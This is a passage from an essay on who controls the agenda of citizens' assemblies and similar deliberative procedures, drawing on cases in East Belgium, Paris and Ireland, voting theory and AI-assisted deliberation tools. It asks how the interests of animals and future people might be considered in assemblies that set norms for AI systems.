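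Council representatives also follow up the recommendations by meeting ministers and sitting in on parliamentary committees, but they cannot make politicians adopt them. The first two assemblies, on care and on inclusive education, made 44 recommendations by Gebauer and colleagues' count. Politicians fully supported eight, supported 18 in modified form, said nine called for something that already existed, and refused nine. Some of the modifications went against what the citizens had intended. Politicians also turned down some ideas, such as one on access to patients' files, because the community had no legal power over the subject. Recommendations on animal welfare would probably meet the same obstacle, since in Belgium the regions, not the language communities, are responsible for it.

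Paris lets a citizens' assembly choose its topics, but gives it more power over topics the city proposes than over those it picks itself. The city selects the assembly's 100 members by lot and replaces them regularly. In 2023 the mayor and her executive offered them three subjects for a bill (policing, homelessness and advertising in public spaces), and they chose homelessness. They also picked a subject of their own, greening the city, but could only make recommendations on it. According to DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law*, the homelessness group then worked with city officials to turn its 43 recommendations into a bill of 20 measures, reworking the text "down to the comma". The city council passed the bill in July 2024.

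The executive therefore controlled which topics could lead to a law, and its officials had a say in which recommendations survived. The open choice is still some evidence of what people raise unprompted. Members chose a subject that concerns plants and perhaps urban wildlife, but residents would enjoy a greener city too, so the choice does not show whose interests members had in mind.

Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014, had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. Parliament gave it eight topics, including same-sex marriage and the voting age, and allowed it to recommend other amendments once it had dealt with those. After public meetings and submissions, the convention added reform of the lower house of parliament, and economic, social and cultural rights. Neither topic concerned animals or future people. A later Irish assembly recommended a referendum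 on protecting biodiversity in the constitution, including legal rights for nature, but parliament had chosen biodiversity as that assembly's subject.

An organiser could easily copy the Irish arrangement by leaving the last weekend free for a topic that members choose. This is less useful than it looks, because experts will have had no time to prepare for the new topic, and members who have spent a month on farm advice will probably choose something close to it.

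### Petitions

People outside the assembly can force a topic onto the agenda by collecting enough signatures on a petition. This removes the organiser's power to ignore a subject, but she still controls the wording of the question, the options and the default.

The number of signatures required affects who controls the agenda. East Belgium at first required 100 for a topic from the public, but Velghe and colleagues report that proposals rarely reached that number, and the parliament abolished the requirement. Any suggestion is now eligible, which makes it easier for the public to propose topics but gives the council more discretion, because it has to choose from a longer list.

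A high threshold favours people who have an organisation behind them. A European Citizens' Initiative, which asks the European Commission to propose a law, needs a million signatures. Several initiatives that reached that number were about animals, including calls to end animal testing, fur farming and the use of cages on farms. These are the clearest evidence that people will raise animals without prompting from the organiser of a deliberation. But charities had spent years building the campaigns behind them, so they are weak evidence of what a random sample of the public would raise. Reaching the threshold also guarantees only a hearing. The Commission promised a proposal on cages by the end of 2023 and missed that date.

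Fewer organisations campaign specifically for future people than for animals, so a high threshold would probably help animals more. A low threshold would help both, unless the same few people send in most of the proposals. Members of the Paris assembly complained of this in proposals published by the City of Paris (2025), calling it the syndrome of "toujours les mêmes" ("always the same people").

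### Options from participants

Participants who can add their own options no longer depend on the organiser to think of everything. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants' additions put accessibility for disabled people on the final list, but not animals or future people. Participants can also remove items, as members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate did when they took the carbon tax off their agenda, although the bodies that steered the convention influenced much of its work.

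Anyone who can add options to the list has some control over the agenda. Tideman was an ordinary member of his class when he nominated Michelle's best friend to split Michelle's vote. An organiser who opens the list should therefore use a voting rule that is independent of clones, or merge similar options by a published rule. She also has to close the list at some point, and whoever adds an option just before then has an advantage because nobody can respond by adding another.

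Even then, members cannot read 1,000 statements, so somebody has to reduce them to a short list. Researchers have begun to give that job to AI systems.

### Options that an AI system drafts

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that starts from opinions participants write in their own words. A language model writes statements to suit particular groups of participants and estimates how well each statement would represent each person. An algorithm uses this output to build a short list of k statements for n participants. It looks for the statement with the strongest support among some group of n/k people, adds it to the list, sets those people aside and repeats the search with the rest.

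The aim is to give any group of at least n/k people who agree closely enough a statement that represents them reasonably well, where n is the number of participants and k is the number of statements. With 100 participants and five statements, a group needs 20 people, so 15 participants who care strongly about animals have no claim to a statement of their own. If the organiser asks for ten statements, a group needs only ten people, and those 15 do have a claim. She can therefore decide whether animals appear by choosing k, even if the system works perfectly.

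*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the method to allow for errors in the model's answers and to limit the total length of the list instead of the number of statements. If the limit is 200 words and each group can claim a share in proportion to its size, the 15 participants could claim 30 words. That is enough for "AI systems should mention serious harm to animals when they give advice" but not for a rule with exceptions.

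*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system designed to find a single statement that a group can accept. Members of a small group write their opinions on a question, and a language model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. Members then criticise the winner, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

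Both systems set the agenda, and so do the people who choose the models and write their instructions. The systems discard most drafts, based on predicted votes, before any participant sees them. If the model is bad at predicting what livestock farmers think, the farmers may never see the draft they would have liked best. A system that looks for common ground may also drop a point early if only one member raised it, and in a group of five, the subject of animals is most likely to come up this way. The member can put the point back when she criticises the draft, but she has to notice that it is missing and be willing to insist.

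An organiser could check for this before relying on such a system. She could take a set of real opinions, add a sentence about animals to one of them, run the system many times on both versions, and compare how often animals appear in the drafts. She should also publish the opinions next to the drafts, so members can see what the system left out.

### Drawing the order by lot

An organiser can give up control over the order of votes by drawing it at random. With the original cycle of Ines, Tom and Ruth, each of the three rules then has a one in three chance of winning. Nobody can accuse the organiser of picking the winner, but chance now determines it, and the outcome is no closer to what the members want.

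Grouping the options by lot can be worse than choosing the agenda carefully. In the invented example with 21 members and five options, there are 105 possible agendas. If every member votes for the set that contains her favourite, the Condorcet winner wins under 42 of them, or 40 per cent. The lottery is still better than leaving the choice to an organiser who wants to defeat the Condorcet winner, since she could always do so. But the Condorcet winner would win a series of one-to-one votes in any order. It is better to choose a type of agenda in which the order matters little and then draw the order by lot.

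In Fischbacher and Schudy's experiment, committees with a random order passed fewer of the proposals that benefited the whole group than committees with a chair did. Randomising the order also doesn't help a topic that isn't on the list. Drawing the topics at random from all the public's suggestions would give animals and future people some chance of being discussed, but every trivial suggestion would have a chance too.

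### Going back to an earlier vote

Members who regret the outcome of a series of votes may want to reopen one, but whether this helps depends on which vote they can reopen. In the triangle example, the assembly ended with a policy that all three members liked less than the default. Reopening only the last vote would change nothing, because A and C would still prefer the final policy to the one before it. A vote between the final policy and the default would restore the default unanimously.

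The organiser could therefore promise a final vote between the group's chosen policy and the default. This would stop her from leading the group to a policy that a majority likes less than the default, though she could still choose among the many policies that a majority prefers to the default. It would also give the default extra protection, which would be bad for animals if the default is that AI systems ignore them.

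A general right to reopen any decision has a different weakness, which is that someone must decide when to stop. When majorities cycle, there is always a majority that wants to reopen the latest decision. In the experiment by Dougherty and colleagues, chairs who could end the process moved results towards the options they preferred. A fixed number of extra rounds may even help an agenda setter who can plan for them.

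Reopening a decision is more useful when the facts or the members have changed. A norm-setting assembly that made no recommendation on animals could meet again after five years with new members. This would also give some of today's children a chance to overturn what the earlier assembly decided for them.

### Votes that members can save

Ordinary majority voting gives strong and weak preferences equal weight. Under storable votes, members can put extra votes on the questions they care about most. Suppose 45 of 100 members favour a rule on animals and 55 oppose it, and each member has one bonus vote to use on any of several proposals. If 30 of the 45 use theirs on the animal rule and only 10 of the 55 do, the rule passes by 75 to 65.

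This could help animals and future people, who depend on a minority that cares a great deal about them. It would also help a minority with a strong interest in defeating the rule, such as farmers.

A chair who sets the order of proposals might get the others to spend their bonus votes early and then bring up the proposal she wants most. Casella found that, in theory, the chair can also gain by being predictable. If everyone knows that she always puts her priority first, they expect her to use her bonus vote there and tend to use theirs on other proposals. In the laboratory, about 40 per cent of participants always put their most important proposal in the same place when they were chair, but other members hardly reacted. Chairs' earnings differed from those of other members by less than 1 per cent.

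The bonus vote itself mattered more. Groups of four earned clearly more with it than they would have under simple majority voting, while groups of three earned about the same either way.

These results cover only a chair who had to announce the whole order at the start and could not add or remove proposals. Casella suspects that the results may carry over to a chair who also chooses the content of the proposals, but she leaves that case for later work. The proposals were unrelated, so the findings apply better to separate questions about animals and future people than to rival drafts of a single rule.

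### Experts who say whose interests are in question

None of these procedures guarantees that anybody will consider animals. The philosopher Jonathan Birch's *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* summarises a proposal from his 2024 book that comes closer. It concerns beings that may be sentient, meaning capable of feelings such as pain, and divides the work between experts and the public.

Experts do not have to agree on whether a crab or an AI system is sentient. They ask whether there is a realistic possibility of it according to at least one view within the range of reasonable disagreement. If so, the being is a "sentience candidate", and it would be negligent not to consider precautions. If the evidence falls short but there is still cause for concern, the being is an "investigation priority", which calls for more research. A citizens' panel of about 150 people, chosen by lot, then judges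 which precautions are proportionate. It puts each option through four tests:

- whether the option is compatible with the public's shared values
- whether it would reduce the risk enough
- whether it avoids unnecessary costs
- whether it is consistent with how society treats other risks

Under this arrangement, the evidence triggers discussion of a group, so the organiser no longer decides whether the group deserves it. She keeps some influence over the options, because somebody still has to shortlist them. Birch criticises Climate Assembly UK because experts drew up its lists and, as far as he can tell, the options did not include the Green Party's plan for a carbon tax of £500 a tonne. He would publish the shortlist well in advance and let interested groups force the panel to consider other feasible options. On its first day, the panel could also vote to add members to speak for animals,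 patients who cannot communicate or, one day, AI systems.

The tests can produce an odd result if the panel votes on them separately. Suppose three members consider a ban on cages for hens, and all think it compatible with shared values. One thinks it would do too little, another that it would cost more than necessary, and the third that it is inconsistent with the treatment of other animals. The ban passes the first test three to none and the others two to one, although no member thinks it passes them all. Birch's procedure ends with a discussion and vote on the final recommendations, which would give the members a chance to notice this.

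Critics have concentrated on the experts' part. Lakhany points out that Birch counts as reasonable biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious. If that view can make a being a candidate, plants and bacteria qualify and the framework gives no guidance. If experts instead insist on scientific evidence that biopsychists think irrelevant, they take a side in the dispute the framework was supposed to avoid. *Sentience and society* raises the related concern that experts' scientific judgments already contain values that the public never gets to weigh. The legal scholar Adenitire worries that looking for common ground among very different moral views will produce only minimal protection for animals.

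Lakhany's objection seems right as a point about neutrality, since any boundary excludes somebody's view. It matters less for the organiser's assembly on farm advice, because hardly any scientist doubts that cows and pigs can suffer. Under the framework, the panel would have to consider precautions for these animals, and Adenitire's worry about how much protection would follow is more serious.

Birch was also a witness in public dialogues on genome editing of farmed animals in 2021 and 2022. Participants saw that editing animals to resist disease could entrench intensive farming, and he thinks they questioned this more readily than the experts did. People given a narrow question about animals can evidently widen it, but the organisers had already chosen the subject.

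The framework does much less for future people. Nobody doubts that people born in 2100 will be able to feel pain, so experts on sentience have nothing to decide. An organiser would need a different trigger for them, such as a requirement to discuss any decision whose effects would be hard to reverse after 30 years.

### Who chooses the procedure

Whoever picks one of these procedures influences everything that follows, and letting the members pick does not remove the problem. Ines, Tom and Ruth could vote on which order of votes to use, but if they know which rule each order leads to, they will rank the orders as they rank the rules. Each of the three orders leads to a different rule, so majorities will cycle over the orders too, and whoever arranges the vote on orders decides which rule wins. Adding another vote on how to hold that vote would give the same power to whoever arranges the new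 vote.

A group could require its voting rule to be self-stable. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a rule self-stable if the group, using that rule, would not replace it with another. This is a weaker recommendation than it sounds, because a rule can survive by being hard to change even when most members prefer another. For example, if 60 of 100 members want to replace a two-thirds rule with simple majority, the two-thirds rule stays in force because they need 67 votes to change it.

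In practice, the regress ends with whoever had authority before the assembly existed. The Paris assembly came close to designing its own system. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Paris*, an article its publisher says was written using AI, the third assembly drafted 20 measures on public participation, which the city council adopted in 2025. One proposal was for permanent assemblies in the city's districts. The City of Paris (2025) framework lets their members choose their own subjects as well as take them from local politicians. But the city council had created the Paris assembly and had to approve its measures. East Belgium's parliament likewise wrote the rules of the Citizens' Council and later changed them.

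Voters can remove a city council or parliament that convenes an assembly, but participants in an assembly convened by an AI developer have no comparable way to hold the company to account, and the company decides whether there will be another one. The organiser of such an assembly could ask the company to commit publicly to a procedure for several assemblies before anyone knows their topics. People who don't know whether the next question will be about livestock, privacy or children have less reason to favour a procedure because of the answer it is likely to produce.

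That works less well for people whose interests stay the same across topics. A company that wants fewer rules will prefer a procedure that produces fewer rules, whatever topics come up. At every level, the people choosing are humans alive today, so a power like the one Birch gives his panels, to add members who speak for animals, will exist only if they create it.
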